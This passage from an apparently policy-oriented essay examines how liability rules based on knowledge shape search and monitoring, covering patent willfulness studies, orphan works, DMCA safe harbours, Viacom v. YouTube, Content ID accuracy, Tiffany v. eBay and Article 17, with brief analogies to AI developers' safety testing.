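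With a 90% chance of infringement, the company would expect to pay $9 million if it didn't know about the patent. Finding the patent and redesigning the phone would save it $6 million, and it wouldn't face triple damages. So finding a patent helps a company if it would want to avoid infringing anyway, but hurts it if it would otherwise have taken the risk.

The loss from knowing about the patent shrinks if courts rarely increase damages. If they tripled damages in only one case in ten, carrying on despite the doubtful patent would cost $2.4 million on average. That is less than the redesign would cost, so the company would carry on, and its loss would be $0.4 million instead of $1 million.

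### How often do courts punish knowledge?

Kimberly Moore counted rulings from 1983 to 2000 on whether patent infringement was willful. Seaman, in *Willful Patent Infringement and Enhanced Damages After In Re Seagate*, compared 309 trial court rulings from the three years before and the three years after *Seagate*. Sandrik reviewed more than 7,000 decisions from 2010 to 2020 and found 260 final rulings on willfulness.

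| Period | Test in force | Share of rulings that found willfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 to 1999 (Moore) | Duty of care | 63.8% |
| September 2004 to August 2007 (Seaman) | Duty of care, mostly after *Knorr-Bremse* | 48.2% |
| August 2007 to July 2010 (Seaman) | *Seagate* | 37.2% |
| January 2010 to June 2016 (Sandrik) | *Seagate* | 37.1% |
| July 2016 to December 2020 (Sandrik) | *Halo* | 64.9% |

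The three studies count slightly different things. Moore left out cases that ended before trial, for example, while Seaman included them.

After *Seagate*, the share of willfulness findings in Seaman's data fell by only 11 percentage points, although many lawyers had expected the decision to make willfulness very hard to prove. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Judges sitting without a jury found willfulness in 18.5% of trials, down from 53.9%, but juries hardly changed. Evidence of copying was the best predictor of a willfulness finding, and a substantial defence was the best predictor that the company would avoid one. Companies had been buying lawyers' opinions for two decades, but these made no statistically significant difference to the outcome.

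The rise after *Halo* was much larger, at 27.8 percentage points, but about half of it came from juries deciding a larger share of the cases. Judges made 85 of the 143 rulings before *Halo* and only 41 of the 117 after it, partly because fewer cases ended on motions before trial. Juries found willfulness about 80% of the time before *Halo* and slightly more often afterwards, while the rate for judges rose from 8% to 27%. If judges had kept deciding the same share of cases, the overall rate would have risen to about 51%, not 65%.

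Even so, very few companies pay higher damages. Of Sandrik's 260 rulings, 129 found willfulness, and 110 of those cases reached a decision on whether to increase the damages. Over eleven years, judges increased them in 70 cases and tripled them in only 16, while patent owners filed about 4,600 suits in 2017 alone. Judges refused in all six cases where they thought the company had acted in good faith, and in 88% of the 25 where it had a legitimate defence. Sandrik also reports that increases became somewhat more common after *Halo*, but the change is not statistically significant and the counts behind it are inconsistent. For the period before *Halo*, they include 68 decisions on increases but only 53 findings of willfulness.

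Sandrik concludes that companies do not need to ignore patents, because reading one does not by itself lead to higher damages. The data do show that a judge is unlikely to raise damages against a company that reads patents and behaves well. But they do not rule out that ignorance protects companies, because Sandrik left out 226 rulings on motions to dismiss, which would have nearly doubled the sample. A company that had never heard of the patent would often win such a motion. Sandrik accepts that bare allegations of willfulness now rarely survive these motions, and that this gives companies a reason to keep ignoring patents.

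Most patent disputes also settle, and the threat of triple damages can raise the settlement amount even when no court awards them. Fighting that threat in court can take years. Halo sued Pulse in 2007 and won a $1.5 million verdict, but the two companies were still litigating over higher damages and interest in February 2025, according to IP Update's *Enhanced Damages*.

### Can a company forbid its engineers to look?

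A company that formally tells its staff not to read patents may create evidence of willful infringement. In *Motiva v. HTC* (2019), Motiva claimed that HTC's Vive virtual reality system infringed its patents on tracking a person's movements. HTC asked the court to dismiss the claim of willful infringement, arguing that Motiva had not shown that HTC knew of the patents before the suit. Motiva replied that HTC had a policy of not reviewing other people's patents and had told its employees to follow it.

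Judge Rodney Gilstrap of the Eastern District of Texas let the claim go ahead. He reasoned that if HTC had such a policy, it could have been willfully blind, and the Supreme Court had accepted willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge in induced infringement cases such as *Global-Tech*. A summary of the ruling hosted by Stanford Law School describes companies as potentially caught in a Catch-22, since reading patents and refusing to read them could both count against them.

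The ruling is a weak precedent. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Gilstrap did not decide whether HTC had the policy or was willfully blind. Sandrik notes that other courts have ruled the opposite way. A company can also largely keep its engineers from reading patents without a written ban, by giving them no time or reason to read them.

### Do engineers stay away because of the penalty?

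Seaman and Sandrik counted court rulings, so their study doesn't show whether engineers read more patents when the penalty became less likely. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, came closer with a survey that asked scientific researchers whether anyone had told them not to read patents. In electronics and software, 37% said yes. Researchers in those fields also worried more about willful infringement than those in biotechnology and chemistry, according to Stanford Law School.

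Many people had received such an instruction, but Ouellette also found that worries about higher damages deterred few researchers from reading patents. Both results can be true, because presumably some engineers ignore the instruction and others would not have read patents anyway.

In an earlier survey, which Ouellette described on IPWatchdog (2013), 64% of 211 nanotechnology researchers had read patents. Of those looking for scientific information, 60% found something technically useful. An engineer who obeys a ban on reading patents may therefore miss useful technical information as well as warnings about infringement.

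In a 2004 survey of biomedical researchers by the sociologist John Walsh and colleagues, only 5% of academic bench scientists regularly checked for patents related to their work, The Scientist reports. Patent owners seldom sue university scientists, so these scientists have less reason than engineers in industry to fear triple damages. If that penalty were the main obstacle to checking, the scientists should check more often than the engineers. Something other than triple damages must be keeping most of them from checking. But because they are seldom sued, they also have less to gain from checking.

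A survey of corporate legal staff by the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade group, found that many companies start developing products without a patent search, even though they are strictly liable for infringement. The survey does not distinguish companies that are afraid of what they might find from those that think searching is a waste of money.

One-off surveys cannot show whether companies changed how much they searched when the law changed, so a better test would follow the same companies over time. If the penalty for willful infringement discourages searching, they should have searched more after *Seagate* made willfulness harder to prove in 2007, and less after *Halo* made it easier in 2016.

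### Why drugs differ from phones

The rule on triple damages is the same for every industry, so it cannot by itself explain why electronics engineers avoid patents more than chemists do. In a suit between two drug companies, Idenix and Gilead, the judge credited the defendant with good faith partly because its managers had gone to the chemists with a patent in hand. They had told them to "look for the holes", meaning areas that nobody else was working on. (This is a single example, and it comes from a lawsuit in which the company wanted to look good.)

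Drug companies can search for patents more easily than phone makers can. A typical pill contains one active molecule, which a handful of patents may cover, and a chemist can compare the molecule with the formula in a patent. The American drug regulator also publishes a list of the patents that manufacturers say cover their approved drugs. A phone has so many components and functions that thousands of patents might cover some part of it.

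The law professor Thomas Cotter, whom Sandrik cites, attributes high-tech companies' habit of ignoring patents to the number of patents and their vagueness. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs five hours to check whether a product infringes one patent. Checking ten patents for a drug would cost $20,000, while checking 5,000 for a phone would cost $10 million. Some of the answers for the phone would also be wrong, because software patents often describe inventions in vague terms. In an article that preceded his work on search, Chiang similarly wrote that companies seem to believe it is cheaper to pay damages when someone sues than to analyse patents beforehand.

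The phone maker's patent search costs far more than the AI developer's $2 million safety test and is less reliable, because the lawyers may miss the right patent or misread it. Strict liability makes the company care about the damages, but it doesn't make the search cheaper or more reliable.

Patent lawsuits fit this explanation. Christopher Cotropia and Mark Lemley examined 193 patent cases filed from 2000 to 2007. Drug cases usually involve allegations of copying, for technical reasons, but outside the drug industry patent owners alleged copying in only 8 of 177 cases, according to Patent Progress. Most of the other non-drug defendants had apparently come up with the invention themselves, without finding the patent.

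Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, had its own American patent on its wireless email technology when a small company, NTP, wrote to say that the device infringed older patents. A court ordered Research in Motion to stop infringing, and it paid NTP $612.5 million in 2006 to avoid a shutdown. Goold (2020) uses the case in *Patent Accidents* to illustrate how a company can infringe while sincerely believing that the technology is its own.

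Still, the number and vagueness of patents can't be the whole explanation. If reading patents were merely a waste of time, lawyers would not need to forbid it. The threat of triple damages and the difficulty of searching probably reinforce each other. As the phone example showed, a company loses by learning about doubtful patents, and electronics has far more of those than chemistry. The threat would then discourage software engineers a good deal from reading patents but chemists only a little, which is roughly what Ouellette's survey suggests.

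In *Enhancing Patent Damages*, Karshtedt objects that courts treat a company that searches for patents in good faith worse than one that deliberately avoids looking. In product liability cases, courts can often award punitive damages against a manufacturer that recklessly disregarded a danger, even if it did not know of the particular defect. Karshtedt would similarly let judges increase patent damages for a reckless failure to search.

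Karshtedt's proposal would allow for differences between industries. A drug company that never checked the few patents on a molecule might well be reckless, while a phone maker that failed to read 5,000 patents might not be. That seems sensible, but the threat of being found reckless would then be weakest in the industries where companies now search least. The proposal could remove the phone maker's reason to avoid reading patents without giving it much reason to look for them.

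### Why publishers and film producers do search

Copyright law also combines strict liability with higher damages for willful infringement, yet nobody advises film producers to avoid finding out who painted a picture on the set. The main reason is that a person infringes copyright only by copying, whereas a company can infringe a patent with a device it invented independently. A producer who uses a painting therefore already knows that it exists, but still has to find out whether copyright protects it and who can give permission.

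Seeking permission, which the industry calls clearance, also produces simple evidence. A signed licence settles most questions about a song or a photograph, while a lawyer's opinion on a software patent may not settle any. Film distributors commonly require producers to insure against copyright claims, and insurers commonly want to know that the producer has cleared the rights. An insurer can check a folder of licences with fairly little work, which makes it easier to avoid the problem that insurance creates when insurers cannot tell who has looked for risks.

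Clearance is much harder when the owner cannot be found. Goold's *A Radical Restructuring?* points out that books from the academic publisher Palgrave Macmillan often open with an apology for "any accidental infringement where copyright has proved untraceable". The apology does not change Palgrave's liability. If an owner turns up, Palgrave owes damages however hard it searched, and a court may order it to stop selling the book.

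Small users of photographs face the same rule with less help. A bakery might hire a web designer who puts a stock photograph of a cake on its site and wrongly says that the licence covers it. The bakery has then infringed, even though it suspected nothing. American courts can cut the minimum award to $200 per work for innocent infringers, but Pamela Samuelson and Tara Wheatland, whom Goold cites, found that courts "essentially never" do. The bakery could have asked to see the licence in five minutes. If the designer had produced a convincing forgery, further checking would have taken far longer and would rarely have been worthwhile.

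### Books without owners

An orphan work is one that may still be under copyright but whose owner can't be found. In May 2011 the University of Michigan announced a project to put out-of-print books from its library online. It searched for the owners, published a list of the books that seemed to be orphan works, and asked anyone with a claim to come forward. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, took legal action, and the university suspended the project indefinitely.

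Some of the books on such a list may be out of copyright, and the owners of others might never have objected. Readers lose access to those books because the library cannot tell which ones they are. However, the Authors Guild quickly traced the living author of one supposed orphan, and the university admitted serious errors in its search method.

Copyright owners used to be easier to find. In the nineteenth century, American authors had to register their works and mark copies with a notice. Goold argues that strict liability was reasonable when a user could consult a register, and quotes Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1916 that without those safeguards "it could not be a tort innocently to copy a copyrighted work". Copyright now lasts much longer and arises without registration, but liability is still strict.

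### Should a careful searcher have to pay?

Goold would replace strict liability for accidental infringement with negligence, so a user who had taken reasonable care to avoid infringing would owe nothing. The main aim is to give owners a reason to make searching easier. Under strict liability, users already have good reason to search, but owners have no reason to help them because they will be compensated anyway.

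Goold sets out the argument in symbols, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. A library wants to put one old book online. If the library doesn't search for the copyright owner and the owner doesn't register, there is a 20% chance of an infringement that costs the owner $1,000 in lost fees. A search would cost the library $50 and, on its own, cut the chance to 10%. Registration would cost the owner $20 and, on its own, cut the chance to 12%. Doing both would cut it to 2%, because the search would then usually find the owner.

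Under strict liability, the library searches because spending $50 on a search cuts its average damages from $200 to $100. The owner saves the $20 cost of registering and waits. Under negligence, the library still searches, because a court would call it careless not to spend $50 to prevent $100 of expected loss. Once the library has searched, it owes nothing, so the owner has to bear any loss and therefore registers.

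| Rule | Library's average cost | Owner's average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 search + $100 damages | $0 | $150 |
| Negligence | $50 search | $20 registration + $20 loss | $90 |
| Strict liability, with no damages for an owner who fails to register | $50 search + $20 damages | $20 registration | $90 |

The best reply to Goold seems to be the one in the last row, that a court can get owners to register by refusing to compensate those who do not, without excusing users who search. The court then only has to decide whether the owner registered, which is much simpler than deciding whether the library searched hard enough. The Michigan project shows how awkward that judgment could be. The university designed a search and published the results, but still missed an author whom the Guild found quickly. Strict liability also makes the library pay for the remaining $20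 of expected harm, which gives it a reason to ask whether the project is worth doing.

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, restricts this alternative by limiting how far a country can make an author's rights depend on registration. Also, an heir who does not know she owns the copyright in her great-uncle's novel will not register it under any rule. For many orphan works, the owner's incentives may therefore not matter much, and the choice is between making the user pay and leaving the work unused.

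Goold was responding to a milder reform proposed by Abraham Bell and Gideon Parchomovsky, who would keep strict liability but make inadvertent infringers pay only for the owner's actual loss. Goold says that owners would still wait to collect their damages, which is true in the example. But the reform might do more to affect whether people use orphan works at all. Ordinary statutory damages can reach $30,000 per work, so a commercial publisher with a 10% risk of infringing could expect to pay up to $3,000 on average for a book whose owner would lose only $100 on average. The publisher may give up on that book because the damages are thirty times the harm, rather than because liability is strict.

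Goold makes the same case for negligence in patent law. A company could then defend itself by showing that it had searched the register, inspected relevant products for patent notices or reviewed its competitors' patents. He concedes the case is weaker there because every patent owner has to register. Other scholars object that judging each company's care would cost too much and that inventors need the protection of strict liability. Under American patent law, owners who sell their invention without marking it properly can already lose damages.

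British courts apply a rule somewhat like Goold's. They do not award damages against an infringer who did not know of the patent and had no reasonable grounds to suppose that it existed. Refusing to look at patents therefore does little to protect a company that had good reason to suspect that one covered its product.

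## What did online platforms do when they answered only for infringement they knew about?

Since 1998, American copyright law has largely protected online platforms from paying for what their users upload, as long as they remove infringing material once they know about it. Many platforms have done little more than that. A few large ones, notably YouTube and eBay, have looked for infringement much harder than American law required, for reasons that had at least as much to do with money as with law. Platforms are better evidence about monitoring than about search, because a video site cannot check a clip before someone uploads it, whereas a manufacturer can look for patents before it builds anything.

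### Notice and takedown

In the 1990s a website that automatically published an infringing upload risked liability for it without knowing it was there. Congress addressed this in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 512 of the act created four safe harbours, which protect online services from liability if they meet certain conditions. The most important one here, section 512(c), covers services that store material for their users, such as video sites. The Second Circuit's *Viacom Int’l, Inc., Football Ass’n Premier League Ltd. v. YouTube, Inc* (2012), a federal appeals court ruling, sets out three main conditions:

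- The service does not actually know that the material infringes and is not aware of facts that make the infringement apparent. If it gains either kind of knowledge, it quickly removes the material.
- It does not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.
- It quickly removes material that a copyright owner reports in a proper notice.

The service must also appoint an agent to receive notices, have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and accommodate standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify their works.

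Suppose a user uploads a new film on Friday night and a million people watch it over the weekend. The studio sends a notice with the film's web address on Monday, and the site takes the film down on Tuesday. The site owes nothing if nobody there had noticed the film before Monday. It could have found the film on Saturday by searching for the title, but under section 512(m) it doesn't have to monitor uploads to keep its protection.

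Lawyers call awareness of apparent infringement "red flag" knowledge. A moderator might watch a full television episode on the site and sincerely believe that the uploader had permission. The moderator does not actually know that the episode infringes, but has red flag knowledge if the infringement would have been obvious to a reasonable person who saw the same thing. This resembles constructive knowledge but is narrower, because the moderator must have seen the facts that make the infringement obvious. A service whose staff never watched the episode has neither actual nor red flag knowledge.

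(The safe harbour has mattered less since *Cox v. Sony* replaced the knowledge test with one of intent in 2026.)

### What did YouTube know?

Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube in March 2007, four months after Google bought the site for $1.65 billion. The English Premier League and other copyright owners brought a second suit in May. The two suits covered roughly 79,000 clips.

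YouTube knew that it had a copyright problem. According to Viacom's evidence, YouTube employees had estimated that 75–80% of the videos people streamed contained copyrighted material. That figure overstates the infringement, since copyright owners also upload their own work. But the bank advising Google reportedly estimated that more than 60% of the site's content was "premium" copyrighted material, and that owners had authorised only a tenth of that material.

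The Second Circuit held that such estimates were not enough by themselves to remove YouTube's protection. A service must remove infringing material quickly once it knows about it, which it can do only if it knows which items to remove. The court therefore read both kinds of knowledge as knowledge of specific items. Otherwise, a general suspicion would have given a service a vague duty to take "commercially reasonable steps", which the statute does not mention.

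The founders' emails were a greater legal risk to YouTube because they discussed particular clips. In July 2005 Chad Hurley wanted to reject some Bud Light commercials, and Steve Chen asked to leave them up, since "another week or two can't hurt". A month later Hurley worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle. Chen preferred to wait for a letter from CNN's lawyers, and the third founder, Jawed Karim, suggested removing the clip "once we're bigger and better known". The court thought a jury could find from such exchanges that YouTube had actual knowledge of infringement, though it was unclear whether the lawsuit covered any of these clips. It sent the case back to the trial court.

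There Viacom's case collapsed for lack of records. The federal trial court in Manhattan, in the S.D.N.Y.'s *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc* (2013), describes how YouTube listed 63,060 clips and challenged Viacom to show how the company had known about each one. Viacom admitted that neither side had the evidence to go through them clip by clip. It argued that YouTube should lose for that reason, since YouTube was the one claiming the protection. Judge Louis Stanton rejected this argument because Congress had made copyright owners responsible for identifying infringements. He thought the system practical: Viacom had reported some 100,000 videos in 2007, and YouTube had removed them by the next business day. (Viacom appealed again, and the two sides settled in 2014.)

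In a March 2006 memo, Karim reported that clips of *Family Guy*, *South Park*, *The Daily Show* and other well-known programmes were still on the site, and recommended removing content that was "blatantly illegal". He did not give the clips' web addresses. More than 450 clips of those shows were on YouTube at the time, and somebody would have had to review them all to find the ones Karim had seen. Stanton held that the law excused YouTube from conducting that review.

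If Karim had pasted in the links, YouTube would have had to remove those clips or risk paying damages for them. So a vague memo was safer for the company than a precise one. The appeals court had tried to limit this advantage by ruling that willful blindness could count as knowledge under section 512. But Stanton also applied that doctrine only to specific infringements, and found that Viacom had not shown that YouTube was willfully blind to any.

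### Did the rule make YouTube look less?

Viacom presented evidence that YouTube had reduced its chances of finding infringements. YouTube switched off a feature that let users flag infringing videos and decided not to build automatic alerts for copyright owners. By Viacom's account, YouTube eventually stopped regular monitoring and waited for notices. In 2005 YouTube's founders discussed removing whole films and full television episodes while keeping music videos, news, sports and comedy clips, partly because they feared losing traffic. Judge Stanton ruled that YouTube kept its protection whatever its motives for limiting its monitoring.

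This looks much like what the theory predicts from a company liable only for what it knows, but it is weak evidence that the legal rule caused the behaviour. The account comes from YouTube's opponent, and a young company trying to grow had an obvious commercial reason to keep popular clips online. Disabling the flags would also have saved staff time reviewing them.

Close supervision carried a separate legal risk, because a service that profits from infringement loses its protection if it has the right and ability to control the infringing activity. In 2002 a California court found such control at Cybernet Ventures, which monitored its members' websites, gave them detailed instructions about content and refused access to those that disobeyed. Later courts held that the ability to remove material is not enough to show control, since every service that complies with section 512 can do that.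 But checking uploads before publication, together with advising users on content and editing it, could still count against a service. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised a video site to remove what copyright owners reported and do little else to supervise uploads.

### Five billion requests a year

Platforms did not have to look for infringement, so copyright owners searched for it themselves. Many hired companies that search the web with software and send notices automatically. Google Search handled about 250,000 notices a year fifteen years ago. In 2025 it processed more than five billion removal requests, according to *A DMCA “Bot War”*, an article on the copyright and piracy news site TorrentFreak. Many of the pages in those requests had never appeared in Google's index, so there was nothing to remove.

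Sending a notice costs very little once the software exists, and many notices are poor. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, found "surprisingly high percentages" of questionable notices, from both people and software. Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) report that the problems with automated notices were mostly in identifying the right work, while notices from smaller copyright owners more often had something wrong with the underlying claim. Better matching software would help with the first problem but not with an owner who misunderstands copyright law.

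A platform often has little reason to reject a bad notice. Suppose a clip earns it $2 in advertising, and a court would award $750, the ordinary minimum for a work, if the clip turned out to infringe. If the platform expected every owner it turned down to sue, it would remove any clip with more than about a one in 375 chance of infringing, including one that was 99% likely to be lawful. If it expected only one owner in a hundred to sue, it would keep the clip whenever the chance of infringement was below about 27%. These figures ignore legal fees, which would make the platform more cautious. So a notice system can lead platforms to remove too much even while it discourages them from looking for infringement on their own.

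Uploaders can object by sending a counter-notice. In 2025, YouTube uploaders contested just over 267,000 removals, or 9.9% of those requested through the site's public web form. YouTube's reviewers thought that more than 6% of the requests sent through the form probably came from people falsely claiming to own the copyright. These figures come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which summarises YouTube's transparency report.

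Some services did more than respond to notices. Karaganis and Urban point out that a service may add its own technology, although the law requires little more than a policy on repeat infringers. Urban and her co-authors found that a few had replaced notice and takedown with filtering.

### How Content ID works

YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material, Content ID, is the largest example of voluntary monitoring. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording of a song. Software turns the recording into a compact description called a fingerprint and compares every new upload with its database of fingerprints. For music, it first looks for the same recording. If it doesn't find one, it compares the melody to catch cover versions. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience, or leaves it up and sends the owner the advertising money, depending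 on what the owner chose in advance.

Content ID handled 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, and accounted for over 99% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Only 7,626 rights holders had access to it and 4,454 used it, compared with 295,531 that used the web form. Rights holders using Content ID chose to collect advertising money on more than 90% of claims. By December 2024 YouTube had paid them over $12 billion in total.

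Uploaders disputed about 12.8 million of the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes, usually because the claimant withdrew or did not reply within 30 days. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the claimant had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of those, or about a hundred at most, led to a lawsuit.

The low dispute rate does not show that the claims are correct. Someone whose holiday video has forty views loses almost nothing to a false claim and may not bother to object. Comparing the claims with music whose legal status is already known is a better test, and Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, did this by uploading thousands of private videos with a blank screen and a soundtrack. (Their paper is a preliminary draft, so the figures may change.)

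Researchers uploaded 4,000 clips of copyrighted commercial recordings, and YouTube's Content ID claimed 55% of them. It identified the right work in 97.9% of its claims. The matching software seems to work well, and most of the misses probably involved recordings that nobody had put in the database. Among recordings of average popularity, Content ID claimed about 90% of those from the three major record companies and 58% of those from other labels. Some small labels may not want to take part, while others can get access only by paying an intermediary.

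The team also uploaded 790 recordings of old classical music. Nobody should have been able to claim these through Content ID, because the compositions were out of copyright and the performers had released the recordings under free licences. Content ID still claimed 45% of them. It usually identified the piece correctly but matched the recording to a different performance. For example, it matched a 1960s recording of a Bach suite to one from 2010. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 19% of the claims on this music. One of the disputed pieces was a work by Haydn that the database attributed to Bartók.

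This does not mean that 45% of all Content ID claims are wrong. Classical music is unusually hard for the system because hundreds of performers record the same notes. The researchers also chose these recordings because any claim on them would be a mistake. But YouTube relies on rights holders to say what they own and does not require them to enter a copyright's expiry date. In another sample, 49% of the claims on compositions that were out of copyright in the United States still applied there.

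### Why did YouTube monitor more than it had to?

Litigation probably explains why YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year Viacom sued it for $1 billion. Arnórsson and colleagues write that YouTube developed the system in response to legal pressure. Nobody could be sure then how courts would interpret section 512, and with a claim that large against it, YouTube had reason to show that it was doing something about piracy.

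Fear of damages is a less convincing explanation for what happened afterwards. YouTube won in the trial court in 2010 and again in 2013, and in between the appeals court confirmed that it did not have to monitor. YouTube could have cut back if it had been monitoring only to avoid damages, but Content ID kept growing.

YouTube also needed licences from the companies whose material its users were uploading. The S.D.N.Y. ruling cites evidence that in its early years YouTube used fingerprinting to block infringing uploads only for owners that had agreed to license their work and share revenue. Viacom had not agreed, so it had to find the videos it wanted removed and mark them with a tool YouTube provided. This meant YouTube could offer its monitoring as part of a licensing deal. Stanton accepted that YouTube had left much of the searching to the studios for business reasons, and held that the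 law allowed it to do so.

Advertising gave both sides a reason to keep the arrangement. Suppose a fan's video would earn $100 over its lifetime. Under Content ID, YouTube would split that evenly with the record company. Without Content ID, YouTube would keep all the money until a notice arrived and then get nothing more. YouTube does better by sharing if the notice would have arrived before the video had earned $50. Sharing becomes more attractive to YouTube as owners get faster at finding infringing videos, so section 512 may have encouraged monitoring indirectly by giving owners a quick way to get videos removed. Grosse Ruse-Khan's *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* describes a general shift among platforms from blocking users' uploads to making money from them.

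Litigation, licensing and advertising all gave YouTube reasons to look for infringement, so we can't tell from its history how much each contributed. But a platform can profit from finding pirated music by selling advertising next to it, while an AI developer that finds a hazard in its model has nothing comparable to sell.

### Fake Tiffany jewellery on eBay

eBay could not sell what it found either, yet it spent a great deal on looking. Section 512 covers copyright, not trademarks, so when the jeweller Tiffany sued eBay in 2004 over counterfeit jewellery on its site, the courts had to apply general trademark law. The Second Circuit's *Tiffany Inc. v. eBay, Inc* (2010) describes what eBay was doing at the time. It spent up to $20 million a year on tools to promote trust and safety and had some 4,000 employees working on those issues, more than 200 of them solely on infringement. Software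 looked for suspicious listings, using about 90 keywords for Tiffany products alone. eBay also removed reported listings within 24 hours, and suspended tens of thousands of sellers a year on suspicion of infringement.

Counterfeits were still sold on eBay. Tiffany bought jewellery there in 2004 and 2005 and found that 73.1% and 75.5% of it was fake. The trial judge considered the method flawed and did not accept these percentages, but found that a "significant portion" of the Tiffany silver jewellery on eBay was counterfeit. Fakes were difficult to detect because eBay never handled the goods, and even an expert often has to examine a piece to tell whether it is genuine. eBay could also have lost money by being too strict. It earned $4.1 million in about four years from jewellery and watch sales with "Tiffany" in the title, and had advertised "Tiffany & Co. under $50". Tiffany had a commercial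 motive too, since removing genuine second-hand jewellery would have reduced competition for its shops.

eBay won on trademark infringement, because it knew in general that some sellers were offering fakes but removed the specific listings it learned about. Tiffany had warned that such a rule would give eBay no incentive to look for counterfeits. As the law firm Manatt's *Tiffany v. eBay* explains, the appeals court was unconvinced because selling fakes was bad for eBay's own business. Buyers who felt cheated would hesitate to come back. In the last six weeks of 2004, 125 customers complained about Tiffany items they thought were counterfeit.

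The court was right that the fear of losing customers can make a company look for infringement even under a lenient rule. But eBay's efforts don't show that a knowledge-based rule is harmless, because they also helped eBay in court. Its $20 million of spending and 4,000 employees made it hard to portray the company as willfully blind.

How much infringement hurts a platform's reputation also depends on who bears the loss. Someone who buys a fake bracelet on eBay may complain to eBay, but someone who watches a pirated episode of *South Park* on YouTube is usually happy, and the loss falls on Viacom. Reputation therefore gave eBay a stronger reason to look for counterfeits than it gave YouTube to look for pirated clips. It would likewise give an AI developer a stronger reason to look for errors that annoy its users than for misuse that harms strangers, unless the strangers' losses made the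 news.

On 30 June 2008, two weeks before the American trial judge ruled against Tiffany, the Paris Commercial Court ruled against eBay in a suit by the fashion company Louis Vuitton. According to the law firm Amster Rothstein and Ebenstein, the court held that eBay had a duty to prevent the sale of counterfeits and ordered it to pay about €20 million. An appeals court later reduced the damages. Courts elsewhere have ruled both ways.

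The two decisions made a useful comparison possible, because the same company had to prevent counterfeits in one country and remove the ones it knew about in another. Repeated test purchases on the French and American sites, before and after 2008, could have shown whether the stricter duty reduced the number of fakes. The judgments show only that judges disagreed about the law.

### Europe makes platforms answer for uploads

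In 2019 the European Union changed the rule for platforms that store large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by users and organise and promote it for profit. Under Article 17 of that year's copyright directive, such a platform counts as communicating the material to the public itself, so it is directly liable for unlicensed uploads. It can avoid liability by showing that it made best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners had given it the information to identify, quickly removed whatever owners reported, and tried to prevent anyone from uploading the same work again.

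| What the owner has done | Platform's position under section 512(c) | Platform's position under Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Protected unless it knows about a specific infringing item | Must make best efforts to get a licence |
| Supplied information that identifies the work | Need not use it to filter uploads | Must make best efforts to keep the work out |
| Reported an infringing copy | Must remove that copy | Must remove it and try to keep it from coming back |

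Article 17 is closer to negligence than to strict liability, because a platform that tries hard enough does not have to pay for the uploads it misses. But a platform can no longer defend itself just by saying it didn't know about an upload. Under Article 17, if Viacom had supplied reference files for *South Park*, YouTube could not have relied on Karim's memo being vague.

Critics predicted that platforms would block too much. A platform that lets an infringing video through may have to pay damages, while one that blocks a lawful parody usually loses only a little goodwill. To counter this, the directive protects quotation, criticism and parody, and requires a complaints procedure in which people, not just software, review the decisions. It also rules out a general duty to monitor. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Article 17 against a challenge from Poland, on the understanding that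 platforms may use only filters that can adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Parodies are hard for filters to classify because a parody of a song may contain a lot of the original.

The evidence on what has happened since is much thinner than these predictions. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, interviewed people who make content for social media. Most censored themselves, avoided certain material or changed their work before posting it, because they feared copyright penalties and could not make use of the appeals process. If this is common, counting blocked videos understates the effect of filtering, since some lawful videos never reach the filter. But the interviews cannot show how many creators changed their work because of Article 17 and how many would have done so anyway, since Content ID was already claiming their videos years before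 the directive.

The Content ID audit has a similar limitation, because the researchers did not run the same test before 2019 and so nobody can tell from their results whether accuracy had improved. They uploaded their videos between late 2023 and early 2025, after the 2021 deadline for putting Article 17 into national law. YouTube was still missing many protected recordings and claiming free ones, so the directive had not made its filtering accurate. The missed recordings don't show that YouTube was breaking the law, since a platform need not filter for a work if the owner has supplied no information about it.

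Any increase in licensing is just as hard to attribute to Article 17. Music owners now let most of the videos they claim stay up in return for advertising money, but they do the same in the United States, where section 512 still applies. European collecting societies, which license music for composers, also have agreements with YouTube. A convincing study would have to compare the number and terms of licensing agreements before and after the new rule, preferably on platforms that had few licences to begin with.

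For smaller platforms, the main worry is the cost of filtering. A filter that cost €500,000 a year would hardly matter to Google but would take half the revenue of a site with a turnover of €1 million. The directive therefore gives lighter duties to services that have operated in the EU for less than three years and have an annual turnover below €10 million. These services must seek licences and remove what owners report, but only those with more than five million visitors a month must also prevent repeat uploads. A small site loses these lighter duties after three years even if it has not grown, although what counts as best efforts still depends partly on its size and on the cost of the technology.

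The prediction that such sites will close, sell themselves or stop accepting uploads is based on their costs rather than on measured effects. YouTube is a poor test of it because it had already run Content ID for over a decade when the directive passed. A medium-sized European video site that had no filter in 2019 would be a better test, because it had to decide whether to buy one.

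## How do courts treat a company that avoids knowing, or knows and does nothing?

American courts have generally refused to protect companies that took active steps to stay ignorant, since companies could otherwise easily escape a rule based on what they knew. Courts have become more lenient towards companies that know and do nothing. Since March 2026, a company that merely keeps serving customers it knows are infringing copyright is generally not liable for contributory infringement.

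### The copied deep fryer

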